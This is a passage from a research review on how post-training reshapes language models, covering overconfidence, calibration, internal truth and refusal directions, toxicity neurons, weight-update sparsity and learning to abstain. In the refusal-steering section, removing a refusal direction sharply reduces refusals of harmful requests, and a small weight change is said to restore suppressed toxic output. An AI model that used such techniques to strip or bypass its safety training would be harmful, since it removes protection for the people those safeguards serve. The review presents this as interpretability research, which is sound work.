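They conclude that changes to the model's parameters account for most of the increase. Their counts don't support this, because in two of the three models most of the increase disappears without the chat format. The test is also confounded, because the base models' prompt contained an instruction and two worked examples, and the plain prompt for the instruct models contained neither. Without examples, an instruct model may phrase its answer less predictably, which would lower its measured confidence.

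Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*. They tested six pairs of models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU and gave the base and instruct versions the same plain prompt. Average ECE was 0.06 for the base models and 0.19 for the instruct models. Adding the chat format raised the instruct average to 0.22.

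In this test, the trained parameters account for more than four-fifths of the change. The answer was always a single letter, so the format could hardly affect the wording. The format may matter more in open questions, where the wording can vary. Both studies compare base models with finished instruct models, so neither isolates the effect of preference training.

### Repeated sampling and the network's layers

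A common way to detect a doubtful answer is to ask again and see whether it changes. Huang and colleagues tried this on confident errors, sampling ten new answers per question at a temperature of 0.7. The same false answer persisted in 68% of cases for Mistral 7B and 72% for Qwen3 8B. The right answer appeared in at most about 7% of cases.

This persistence is partly a result of selecting answers to which the model gave a very high probability, since such answers will usually recur in new samples. Still, agreement between samples hardly separated confident errors from confident right answers, with an AUROC of 0.54 for Mistral and 0.52 for Qwen.

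They also looked for the point in the network where confident errors form. The model is a transformer, which passes its input through a stack of layers. They used the logit lens, which converts the state after each layer into next-token scores, as if that layer were the last. In the 32-layer instruct version of Mistral 7B, the final choice became fixed at about layer 28 for errors and layer 27 for right answers. The two highest-scoring tokens had almost equal scores until about 85% of the way through the network. The gap then grew to more than 4 points within three layers. A 4-point gap makes the top token about 55 times as likely as the next.

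The base model showed nearly the same pattern in its few confident errors, which is unsurprising because the researchers included only answers that ended with at least 95% confidence. The comparison shows where in the model confident answers form, but not why training produces more of them. The preprint is also inconsistent about uncertainty in the middle layers. The main text describes it as high in all groups, while an appendix reports a sharp drop in the trained models.

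A further test suggests that the network still has some information about which answers are wrong. Huang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the network's internal state to separate confident right answers from confident errors. Around the middle layer of Mistral 7B, the AUROC was 0.75 for the base model and 0.77 after ten passes of DPO. Near the last layer, it was about 0.81 for the base model and 0.80 after DPO. The preprint reports using 2,000 errors in this test but fewer than 100 confident errors by the base model in its main results, so the base model's scores may come from answers that another model wrote.

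If the result holds, DPO left the information largely intact, but the final probabilities do not reflect it well. A classifier may be able to extract the information even if the model doesn't use it when choosing a token.

### Confidence stated in words

Users of a chat assistant usually can't see token probabilities, but they can ask how sure the assistant is. The reply is also generated text, so "I'm 90% sure" may not match the probability the model assigns to its answer.

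Tian and colleagues reported in 2023 that stated confidence was better calibrated than token probabilities in models trained with RLHF. If training distorts the probabilities but the model can still describe its uncertainty, asking the model for its confidence would be a simple workaround.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found the opposite on MMLU. For each of the four options, they asked the model how likely it was to be correct, and the model answered with a percentage or with a phrase from "very low" to "very high". In a third method, they asked whether the option was correct and recorded the probability of "true". The table shows average ECE across the six pairs of models.

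| Measure of confidence | Base model | Instruct model, plain prompt | Instruct model, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the option's letter | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.10 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.61 |
| Stated phrase | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

The instruct models were worse calibrated than the base models by every measure. In all six instruct models, stated confidence was also worse calibrated than letter probabilities in the chat format.

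The comparison with letter probabilities is not quite fair, though. The probabilities of the four letters can't add up to more than 100%, so they average at most 25%, which is also the share of options that are correct. Confidences stated separately for each option have no such limit, and a model that states 80% for every option has an ECE of 0.55. A model could do badly on this test and still give a reasonable estimate for the one answer it would have chosen, which is closer to how people use an assistant. The result shows that stated percentages can be badly inconsistent with one another, but it doesn't refute Tian and colleagues.

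Preference training can directly affect stated confidence, because the statement is part of the response that the reward model scores. Leng and colleagues reported in 2025 that reward models used for RLHF tend to give higher scores to highly confident responses, whether or not they are correct. For example, "I'm 95% sure" might score 0.2 points higher than "I'm 60% sure" after the same answer. If β is 0.1, the optimal policy under the RLHF objective then multiplies the odds of the more confident statement over the less confident one by 7.4, and the probability of the answer itself need not change.

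### Why models are more confident in their own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also found that stated confidence in an answer depends on who appears to have given it. They showed an instruct model a question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared either in the assistant's earlier message, as if the model had written it, or in the user's message.

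Models were more confident when the answer appeared to be their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 for stated percentages and 27 for stated phrases. Calibration was also worse, with expected calibration error higher by 0.10, 0.18 and 0.26 respectively. Depending on the method, the model's confidence in the four options added up to between 198% and 315% when they appeared as the assistant's own answers, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user.

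The researchers call this an ownership bias. Sycophancy would have the opposite effect, since a model that defers to users should be more confident in answers that come from them. The researchers suggest that the model treats an answer in its own message as evidence that it had good grounds for that answer, because otherwise it would have given a different one.

That reasoning would make some sense only for an answer the model had chosen. In the MMLU test, the researchers inserted each of the four options into the assistant's message in turn, so at least three of them were not the model's choice. The position of the text was enough to raise confidence. The pattern also appeared outside multiple choice, in open questions and grade-school mathematics.

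The explanation is only an interpretation. One prompt used "your answer" and the other used "the answer", which may account for part of the gap. Example conversations may also rarely show an assistant doubting what it has just written, so that training makes such doubt improbable. The study doesn't test this, and because it made the comparison only with instruct models, it can't show whether SFT or preference training causes the bias.

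OpenAI's much more recent GPT-5.2 also has this bias. It was more confident in answers that appeared as its own, by 8 percentage points when confidence was measured by the probability of "true", 11 when it stated a percentage and 22 when it stated a phrase. An assistant that has just given a false answer is therefore a poor judge of it, and moving the answer into the user's message gives a somewhat better estimate.

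## What changes inside the network?

To find out whether preference training changes how a model computes its probabilities, researchers have to compare its internal states and parameters before and after training.

### Patching, directions and probes

The models in these studies are transformers. At each layer, a transformer has a list of numbers for every token in the text, called the token's hidden state. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers. Every layer adds to the state in two steps. An attention block brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block then processes each token's state on its own. The last token's state after the final layer determines the next-token probabilities.

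Activation patching tests which of these states affect an answer. A researcher runs the model on "The city of Paris is in France" and saves the states, then runs it on "The city of Seattle is in France" and replaces one state with the matching state from the first run. If the model now labels the false statement as true, the replaced state carries information the answer depends on.

A single state is hard to interpret, but averages can reveal a pattern. Subtracting the average state for false statements from the average state for true ones gives a direction:

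$$t=\bar h_{\text{true}}-\bar h_{\text{false}}$$

To classify a new statement, researchers multiply each number in its state by the matching number in t and add up the results. A high total suggests the statement is true. Such simple classifiers, when applied to internal states, are called probes. Researchers can also add a direction to the states while the model runs (steering) or remove it, and see whether the output changes. To compare directions from two models, they use cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

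### Where facts appear in the network

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied these tools to base, SFT and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Other developers made the SFT versions from the same base models, so they are not earlier stages of the instruct models. The comparison can show what SFT does on its own, but not what preference training adds to it.

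The researchers gave each model four labelled examples and a new statement to label "TRUE" or "FALSE". They then patched one state at a time and recorded how far the answer to a false statement moved towards "TRUE". They averaged the results over many pairs of statements to map which layers and tokens mattered. In both base and trained models, patching affected the answer at the subject of the statement (here the city), the object (the country) and the last token.

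For Llama, the correlation between the base and instruct maps ranged from 0.98 to 0.998 on seven sets of statements about cities, numbers, Spanish words and other facts. One set came from the SFT data, where training seems most likely to have changed the map, and its correlation was also 0.998. The base and SFT maps were about as similar. Mistral's results were much the same, except on one set where its SFT version usually labelled false statements as true.

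These correlations may overstate the agreement. Du and colleagues rescaled each map separately, sorted its values into 20 levels and set the lower ten to zero, which removes differences in overall strength and among the weaker locations. Even so, the maps differed at some locations by as much as 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Patching identifies the states that carry a fact towards the answer, but it does not show which parameters store the fact.

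Du and colleagues next patched states between the base model and the trained model. States from the base model almost always worked in the trained model, but states from the trained model often failed in the base model. They show these results only in diagrams, so the size of the asymmetry is hard to judge. They conclude that post-training keeps the base model's representations of facts and adds new ones. If they are right, this matters for hallucination, because when the base model has a birth year wrong, a trained model that still relies on that representation will probably repeat the mistake.

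### Truth carries over better than refusal

The truthfulness direction also survived post-training. Du and colleagues built probes from five sets of statements and tested them on a sixth. On the Llama instruct model's states, a probe built from the base model correctly classified 81% to 99% of statements, depending on the test set, compared with 82% to 99% for a probe built from the instruct model itself. Their accuracies never differed by more than 4 percentage points.

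Steering the instruct model with the base model's direction worked about as well as steering it with its own. On a scale where 1 is a complete reversal of the instruct model's answers, the base model's direction scored 0.66 to 0.90 and the instruct model's own scored 0.62 to 0.88.

The result for refusal was different. The refusal direction was the difference between a model's average states for 128 harmful requests and for 128 harmless ones. In Llama, the base model's direction had very low cosine similarity with the directions from the SFT and instruct models. The researchers also added each direction while the models answered 100 harmless requests. The table shows how many requests each model refused.

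| Model | No steering | Its own direction | Base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 1% | 59% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B, SFT | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruct | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruct | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, instruct | 3% | 68% | 27% |

In the instruct models, the base model's direction was much less effective. The opposite test, removing a direction while the model responds to harmful requests, gave the same result for Llama and Gemma. In Qwen, however, removing the base model's direction lowered refusals from 85% to 13%, almost as far as removing the instruct model's own direction (4%).

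The failure may be partly due to the base model's direction rather than to the effects of training. The base Llama model refused only 21% of harmful requests, so the difference between its average states may mostly reflect the topics of the requests. Kissane and colleagues reported in 2024 that transfer works the other way, and that an instruct model's refusal direction makes its base model refuse. The base model can therefore already refuse when it is in a suitable state, and training may mainly have changed which requests produce that state.

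The SFT version of Llama is the outlier in the table, at 85%. Du and colleagues suggest that DPO made the instruct model less prone to refuse. Their comparison cannot test this, because the two models also had different SFT data.

### Neurons that control confidence

Huang and colleagues found that confidence in the top token grows mostly in the last layers, and Du and colleagues looked there for a cause of instruct models' overconfidence. The last MLP block contains entropy neurons, which make the next-token probabilities more or less spread out, much as temperature does, with little effect on which token ranks first.

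Du and colleagues picked the ten clearest entropy neurons in each model. In five comparisons, the base and trained models shared eight to ten of these neurons, with nearly the same output weights. The researchers conclude that entropy neurons do not explain the change in confidence. However, they compared only the neurons' weights, not how strongly the neurons activated on real questions. A neuron with unchanged weights has a different effect when earlier layers send it different input, so the evidence does not rule these neurons out.

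### How DPO reduces toxic text

Something similar happens when DPO makes a model less toxic. In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) applied DPO directly to GPT-2 Medium, a small base model, with no SFT in between, so any change is due to preference training. They built 24,576 comparisons, each with a Wikipedia sentence as the prompt, an ordinary continuation as the preferred response and a toxic one as the rejected response. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208.

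Each neuron in an MLP block adds a fixed list of numbers, its value vector, to the state, scaled by how strongly the neuron activates. Some value vectors make insults and swear words more probable. Lee and colleagues found them by training a probe to separate toxic from harmless comments and taking the 128 value vectors most similar to the probe.

DPO barely changed these vectors or the rest of the network, and every component had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version. But the toxic neurons activated less. Lee and colleagues traced this to tiny changes in many neurons of earlier layers, which together shifted the state away from the region where the toxic neurons activate. They describe the ability to write toxic text as bypassed rather than removed, and a small change to the weights restored it.

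In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej, Lee and colleagues (2024) found this explanation incomplete. They also applied DPO directly to base models. Then, in each pre-DPO model, they set the activations of only the 256 most toxic neurons to their post-DPO levels. If those neurons fully explained DPO's effect, this change should reduce toxicity as much as DPO did.

| Model | Before DPO | Toxic neurons changed | Four groups of neurons changed | After DPO |
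|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |

The toxic neurons accounted for 24% of the reduction in GPT-2, 17% in Mistral and about 3% or less in the other two models. Most of the effect came from small shifts in activation across all MLP neurons. After DPO, slightly over half of the neurons pushed the state less towards toxicity than before and the rest pushed it more, for a net reduction.

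The four groups in the table contain only neurons whose shifts reduced toxicity. Some promote toxic words and became less active, while others counteract such words and became more active. Changing these groups lowered toxicity more than DPO did in two models. This is unsurprising because the test left out the neurons whose shifts increased toxicity.

### Political slant

Tam (2026), in *The Neutral Mask*, examined political slant in the base and instruct versions of Llama 3.1 8B. When asked to continue "Medicare for All would", the base model wrote that the proposal would be a disaster, while the instruct model described it neutrally. Tam attributes the differences between the two models to RLHF, but they reflect all of post-training.

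Tam used a probe trained on the instruct model's internal states for 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The probe separated Republican from Democratic tweets with an AUROC of 0.935. On 84 prompts, its scores ranged from −0.50 to 1.25 for the base model, but only from −0.01 to 0.39 for the instruct model. Tam acknowledges that the base model's scores may not measure partisanship at all, because the probe was trained on the instruct model.

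The study also compared the two models using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that broke each state into 64 active features from a shared dictionary of 32,768. Over all 84 prompts, 706 distinct features were active in the base model and 244 in the instruct model. On a given prompt, only about 28% of the active features were the same in both. Five features that corresponded to partisan messages, such as attacks on President Biden, were sometimes active in the base model but never in the instruct model.

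When Tam added one of these features to the base model's states, the model's text on diversity programmes in government became dismissive, while the instruct model's text stayed balanced. Tam concludes that post-training leaves the partisan direction in place but disconnects it from the output.

"Severs" is too strong. In Tam's earlier experiments, amplifying the whole partisan direction reversed positions in the instruct model's text, so the connection seems weaker but still present. Adding a fixed vector to any state changes its score by a fixed amount, whatever the model does with the state. So although steering shifted the partisan score equally in both models, which Tam takes as a sign that the representation still responds, the equal shifts are not evidence about the effects of training.

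The low overlap in active features is compatible with another result from 2024, when Kissane and colleagues found that a dictionary trained on a base model could reconstruct the states of its instruct version. Training can change which features are active on a prompt and still leave both models describable with the same dictionary. Tam's dictionary also came only from tweets, which differ a good deal from an assistant's usual answers.

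### How many weights change

Preference training can leave most of a model's weights unchanged. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared released models before and after a single training stage. They counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO, left 68.5% to 96% of weights unchanged. In the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, DPO left 81.4% unchanged. SFT left only 6% to 15% unchanged.

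The changed weights were spread across nearly all parts of the network. When the researchers repeated DPO but allowed only those weights to change, the resulting model was nearly identical to the fully trained one and did at least as well on tests.

How many weights change seems to depend on the training data rather than the method. DPO left less than 8% of weights unchanged in a model that had not first gone through SFT on similar data, while SFT on a model's own selected answers left about 90% unchanged. Training on text that a model is already likely to write requires little adjustment to its weights. The KL penalty made almost no difference, since 69.8% of weights stayed unchanged with it and 68.8% without it.

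According to later studies, these figures depend heavily on how computers store the weights. The usual format, bfloat16, keeps only two or three significant digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) calculate in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that an update must exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to change its stored value, or about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. A typical update in their RLVR experiments is about 0.000003, so the stored value would change only after about 26 updates in the same direction. At each step, about 99% of weights received a training signal, yet about 99% of the stored values stayed the same. The software kept a more precise copy of the weights in which the small updates could accumulate.

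Another problem is that the fixed threshold of 0.00001 misses some changes. The gaps between bfloat16 values are smaller for smaller weights, so a weight near 0.001 can move to the next available value and still count as unchanged. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a threshold that adjusts for this and found that RLVR left 36% to 92% of weights unchanged, compared with 0.6% to 19% for SFT. Some of these percentages are much lower than those Mukherjee and colleagues reported, but RLVR still changed fewer weights than SFT.

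Zhu and colleagues also found that most of the apparent sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate, and they cite work in which most of it disappeared with a more precise number format. They regard the sparsity as a side effect of training's tendency to concentrate larger changes in particular parts of the network. This tendency persisted across datasets and training methods. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that RLVR mostly changes the middle layers and that more weights change as training continues. All three later studies concern RLVR, so the figures for DPO have not yet been checked in a similar way.

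### From a surviving representation to an unchanged process

There is fairly good evidence that representations survive preference training, but there are several weak points in inferring from these results that the training leaves the generation process unchanged and only redirects its output.

A probe shows that a state contains some information, but not that later layers use it. For example, Huang and colleagues' classifiers detected information about errors that was barely reflected in the final probabilities. Steering is stronger evidence because it shows that a direction can affect the output, but the added vector may be larger than any that occurs in normal use. The truthfulness tests also had models label finished statements, and a model might label "She was born in 1912" as false but still write that sentence when asked for her birth year. Features that respond to known and unknown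 names, covered in the next section, bear more directly on whether a model answers at all.

An intervention that reproduces an effect of training does not prove that training works the same way. Yang and colleagues matched DPO's effect on toxicity in Llama without any training, by adjusting neuron activations according to how each neuron's value vector aligned with the toxicity direction. Such shifts are therefore sufficient to reduce toxicity, but DPO could have reached the same score through a different combination of changes.

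Small changes to weights can also have large effects. Suppose a neuron multiplies each of 4,096 inputs, all either 1 or −1, by a weight of either 0.02 or −0.02, then adds up the results. If the signs of the inputs and weights are unrelated, the total is typically about 1.3 in size. Now suppose training changes every weight by 1%, in whichever direction raises the total for one particular input pattern. That total rises by about 0.8, although the old and new weights have a cosine similarity above 0.9999. For an unrelated input pattern, the total typically changes by only about 0.01. A network can therefore respond very differently to some prompts even though its weights and its other behaviour barely change.

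The experiments on states and directions also used models with at most 9 billion parameters, much smaller than the leading assistants. The only evidence here from larger models is how many weights changed. In the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, Mukherjee and colleagues found that DPO left 95.2% of weights unchanged, a higher share than in the 8-billion-parameter version. But the other 4.8% is about 3.4 billion weights, more than twice as many as changed in the smaller model.

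## How does a model learn to say that it does not know?

A base model rarely answers a question with "I don't know", because that reply is rare in its training text. A question on a web page is usually followed by an answer, and people who don't know the answer tend not to write the page. A base model therefore assigns most of the probability after a question to answers of the expected type, even when it has no information about the subject.

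Researchers at Anthropic tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, an assistant from 2024, with an obscure name. They gave it the words "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" without any conversation format, so that it would continue the text as a base model does. It continued with "pickleball". Nearly every sentence that begins this way ends with a sport, so guessing one is the best prediction.

A base model's probabilities still show the uncertainty, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are often well calibrated on short answers. The model might give football 15%, tennis 8% and pickleball 3%, but decoding picks one sport, so the reader sees a flat statement. To abstain, a model needs an internal signal that it lacks the fact, and training has to connect that signal to words such as "I don't know".

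### Declining by default

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes such a connection in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers split the model's internal states into features, much as Tam did for political slant, and traced how the features activate or suppress one another. One group of features leads the model to reply that it doesn't have enough information. The conversation format alone activates this group, so the model declines any question by default. A second group, which responds to familiar names and topics, suppresses the first.

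Suppose a user asks which sport Michael Jordan plays. His name activates the familiar-name features, which suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model replies "Basketball". When the user asks about Michael Batkin, the "can't answer" features stay active, as they are by default, and features that respond to unfamiliar names strengthen them. They outweigh other features that push the model to name a sport, so the model apologizes instead. When the researchers artificially activated the familiar-name features on the Batkin question, the model claimed that he plays chess.

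The same error occurs without any intervention when a name is familiar but the fact is not. Asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous image-recognition paper that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the familiar-name features, which inhibited the default of declining to answer. Once the model has begun to answer, a famous paper from his field is a likely continuation. When the researchers suppressed the familiar-name features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. It also declined, without any intervention, when they asked about a less famous researcher.

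The circuit therefore responds to whether a name is familiar, which is only a rough guide to whether the model can recall the particular fact. We would expect this to produce many false answers about people who are neither famous nor unknown. Huang and colleagues found a similar pattern in instruct models from other developers, where confident errors were most common for subjects whose Wikipedia pages receive between 10 and 10,000 views a month. That range is wide, though, and they did not check whether familiar-name features were active.

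The evidence for the circuit comes from a few prompts and one finished assistant, so it can't show whether SFT or preference training built the connection. The researchers also had to set features far above their usual levels to change the output, and activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question was not enough to make the model decline. Anthropic acknowledges that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

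Other assistants may not decline by default. In the open models that Huang and colleagues tested, adding the chat format increased the number of confident errors, which would be unexpected if the format triggered abstention. Those models may have had less training in when to decline.

### A signal that exists before post-training

The familiarity signal itself seems to come from pretraining. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) looked for it in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter base versions of Gemma 2, Google's open model. They gave the models incomplete statements about basketball players, films, cities and songs, such as one that left out the director of *12 Angry Men*. They counted a subject as known if the model completed at least two facts correctly and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and excluded the rest.

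They then used sparse autoencoders trained on the base model to find features that were active almost only on known subjects or almost only on unknown ones. The best features worked for all four types of subject. The "unknown" feature was active on the invented film *20 Angry Men* and the misspelled name "Michael Joordan". In the smaller model, the features that best separated known from unknown subjects appeared from about the ninth layer onwards.

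The researchers then tested whether these features also affect the chat model, which Google had trained to decline some questions. They asked it 100 questions about unknown subjects and added a feature's direction to the internal states at the end of the name and at the tokens that close the user's message. Adding the "unknown" direction raised refusals to almost 100% for every type of subject. Adding the "known" direction lowered them only slightly, though it sometimes made the model invent an answer. For example, the model had declined to say when a made-up player called Wilson Brown was born, but with the "known" direction added it gave a date in August 1994.

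The near-100% figure overstates how much the signal matters in normal use, because the added vector was about twice as long as the internal state. In a second, more informative experiment, the researchers changed the chat model's weights so that no part of the network could write the "unknown" direction into the internal state, and refusals fell sharply. This suggests that the chat model normally relies on the direction when it declines to answer. Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but weaker effects.

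Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training reused a mechanism the base model already had. This agrees with the earlier finding that the truthfulness direction persists through post-training. They compared a base model with a finished chat model, so their results don't show which stage of post-training is responsible.

The signal seems to help control whether a base model tries to recall facts about a name, even if the model rarely abstains. Some attention heads (the separate parts of an attention block) carry facts about a name to the end of the prompt. These heads attended less to unknown names than to known ones, and adding the "unknown" direction reduced their attention even to known names.

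The familiarity features are much more weakly connected to what the model says about its own knowledge. When asked whether it was sure it knew a given player or film, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown ones, and steering changed this only a little. The features also don't necessarily show whether a recalled fact is right. An informal forum post, *Entity recognition feature steering in Gemma 2 2B*, reports that the model confidently placed the Eiffel Tower in Dubai when prompted in Arabic, and that steering with familiarity features still worked in that case.

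### Learning to guess by imitation

If the signal already exists, the training examples determine what the model does with it. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the inventors of PPO, argued in a 2023 talk that SFT can teach a model to guess. The people who write example answers don't know which facts the model has absorbed. When an example contains a fact the model lacks, the model learns to state things it has no basis for.

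Suppose a training example gives a scientist's birth year as 1912, but her name never appeared in the base model's training data. Training on this example raises the probability of "1912" after this question. It also raises the probability of giving a year whenever a name is unfamiliar, which affects far more questions. The best label depends on the model as well as the question, since "I don't know" would be right for this model but wrong for a larger one that has learned the date.

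Gekhman and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned a model to answer questions without access to any documents, and varied the share of examples that contained facts new to the model. The model learned these examples much more slowly than those consistent with its existing knowledge. As it learned them, its tendency to hallucinate rose linearly.

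The slow learning suggests stopping training before the model has memorized the new facts, as a precaution. It also implies that a test early in training can miss the damage. The experiment tested how new facts affect a model's use of its existing knowledge. Schulman was concerned with questions the model cannot answer, so the experiment did not test his argument directly.

Later work points to another possible cause. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding from the same year that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model that learns an obscure film was shot in Lisbon may then answer other questions with Lisbon too. A model that has learned to guess should give many different plausible answers, while one that overgeneralizes should keep repeating answers from its fine-tuning data. Both could happen at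 once, and an overall error rate doesn't distinguish between them.

### Changing the label on unfamiliar questions

If unfamiliar examples teach a model to guess, changing their labels should change what it learns. Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, start from the idea that a model cannot easily learn the separate answers to questions it knows nothing about. It can still lower its loss by learning one response pattern for all of them:

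$$P_{\text{unf}}=\arg\min_{P}\sum_{i\,\in\,\text{unfamiliar}}\mathcal{L}(P,s_i)$$

Here s_i is the target answer or reward for example i, 𝓛 is the training loss, and P must be the same for every question. The result is the best possible guess that ignores the question. In SFT, it matches how often each answer appears among the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would default to this guess on new unfamiliar questions.

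They first tested this with Llama 2 7B on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions. They trained one model on data where the right answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D, and another on data where those answers were always B or C. On familiar test questions, both models favoured the right answer. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's answers moved towards an even spread over the four options, and the second's towards half B and half C.

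They then used TriviaQA, where the model writes its own answer. To measure how unfamiliar a question was, they drew 12 answers from the base model and counted the wrong ones. They fine-tuned three models that differed only in the labels.

| Labels in the training data | Behaviour on unfamiliar test questions |
|---|---|
| The right answer to every question | More and more false answers |
| "I don't know" for unfamiliar questions, the right answer for the rest | More and more "I don't know" |
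| The same number of "I don't know" labels, not matched to unfamiliar questions | A mix of both, no matter how unfamiliar the question |

The third model shows that examples of abstention are not enough. Its training data included "I don't know" as often as the second model's did, but the label was unrelated to which questions the model could answer, so it learned to abstain at a fixed rate. An assistant trained this way would decline some questions it could have answered correctly and still make up answers to others.

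All three models received only SFT, but DPO carries a similar risk. If a stronger model wrote the preferred response, that response may contain facts that the model in training lacks. The DPO loss then raises the probability of this unsupported answer relative to the rejected one. DPO can teach the model to say "I don't know" only if the preferred responses include it for questions the model can't answer.

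### Rewarding abstention

Unlike SFT, reinforcement learning does not require anyone to predict which facts the model knows, because it scores the model's own answers. The reward must still make abstaining better than guessing. Kang and colleagues trained models with PPO using two different rewards. Both gave 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one, but the first gave −3 for abstaining and the second gave 0.

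On a four-option question about which the model knows nothing, a random guess earns on average

$$0.25\times 2+0.75\times(-3)=-1.75$$

The first reward gave no credit for abstaining. The second gave −3 for a wrong answer and 0 for abstaining, so answering scores better than abstaining on average only if the chance of being right is above 60%. As the test questions became less familiar, the model trained with the first reward guessed more often, while the model trained with the second abstained more often. Many ordinary tests also give no credit for abstaining, which is one reason guessing persists.

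These rewards used known right answers, but RLHF uses a reward model, which can also lack the facts. Kang and colleagues trained reward models to judge whether an answer was correct, and found that these models also guessed blindly about unfamiliar claims. A reward model rated such claims highly if every unfamiliar answer in its training data was correct, and low if every one was false, whether or not the claims themselves were true.

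Rating a false statement too high does more harm than rating a true one too low, because reinforcement learning then makes the false statement more common. The rater who misses the false year in the birth-year example has the same effect.

Kang and colleagues therefore built a cautious reward model from Llama 2 7B. They trained it on responses from a fine-tuned version of the same base model. That version tends to make false claims about unfamiliar subjects, so the reward model learned to give such claims low scores. For comparison, they trained another reward model on responses from GPT-3.5, which often states true facts that Llama 2 7B hasn't learned. The labels for both reward models came from FActScore, an automatic fact-checking system, with 2 points for each true fact and −3 for each false one.

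Each reward model was used to train a language model to write biographies and summaries of films and books. The table shows the average share of stated facts that were true.

| Training | Biographies | Plot summaries |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 47% | 45% |
| SFT, then PPO with the GPT-3.5-based reward model | 53% | 54% |
| SFT, then PPO with the cautious reward model | 64% | 80% |

The model trained with the cautious reward stated at least as many true facts as the SFT model and far fewer false ones, so the reward did not reduce false claims just by making responses less informative. Its responses were less specific on obscure subjects, though. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, a puppet show from the 1950s, the SFT model invented a small yellow dog and an owner called Jimmy. The model trained with the cautious reward described a series of short films with puppets, which is wrong only about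 the format.

Caution may not explain the whole difference between the two reward models. The cautious one was also trained on text much like the text it later scored, which alone could make its judgements more accurate. FActScore both supplied the rewards and measured the results, so the gains may partly reflect its errors. Kang and colleagues trained each model for a single task, and they leave open whether the method would work for a general assistant.

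### Does the network contain the right answer?

A model may give a false answer even when its internal states contain the right one. In that case, developers could try to get the model to give the right answer. If the fact is absent, the best the model can do is say that it does not know.

Orgad and colleagues reported in 2025 that a model's internal states sometimes contain information about the right answer even when the model usually gives a wrong one. They trained probes on these states to predict whether an answer was correct, and used a probe to choose among several sampled answers to the same question. On some questions, the model nearly always gave the same wrong answer, but the probe selected the rare correct one.

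Huang and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion about confident errors, writing that their probes confirm that the internal states do not retain the right answer. But those probes, described in earlier sections, only separated confident right answers from confident errors. They did not test whether the internal states contained the right answer when the model gave a wrong one. An appendix to the preprint cites the same probes as proof that truth remains detectable in the internal states, which is closer to Orgad and colleagues' result than to the claim in the main text.

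The preprint's main evidence about missing answers comes from next-token probabilities. For 500 confident errors by each of two models, Huang and colleagues recorded the rank of the right answer's first token.

| Model | Questions | Median rank | In the top 5 | Outside the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | PopQA (many obscure subjects) | 42 | 21% | 35% |
| | TriviaQA | 6 | 46% | 8% |
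| Qwen3 8B | PopQA | 16 | 28% | 19% |
| | TriviaQA | 5 | 56% | 6% |

The right answer often ranked near the top on TriviaQA and much lower on PopQA, which fits the idea that models lack many facts about obscure subjects. But even a highly ranked token can have a tiny probability. On average, the right token scored about 10 points lower than the chosen one, which makes the chosen token more than 10,000 times as likely.

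A token's rank is an imperfect measure of what a model has stored. A token can rank fifth just because it begins a common name, and the study doesn't compare the right answer with equally plausible wrong ones. If the right answer is Charles Dickens and the model writes Charles Darwin, the first token is correct but the answer is false. A low rank doesn't prove that a fact is absent either, because a fact can be present in the model's internal states and still have little effect on the output.

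The two studies therefore tested different abilities. Orgad and colleagues tested recognition, since the probe only had to pick the right answer from samples that already included it. The ranks measure how close the model came to producing the answer unprompted. A person may likewise recognize a film director's name in a list without being able to recall it. The studies also examined different errors, since Huang and colleagues included only confident ones.

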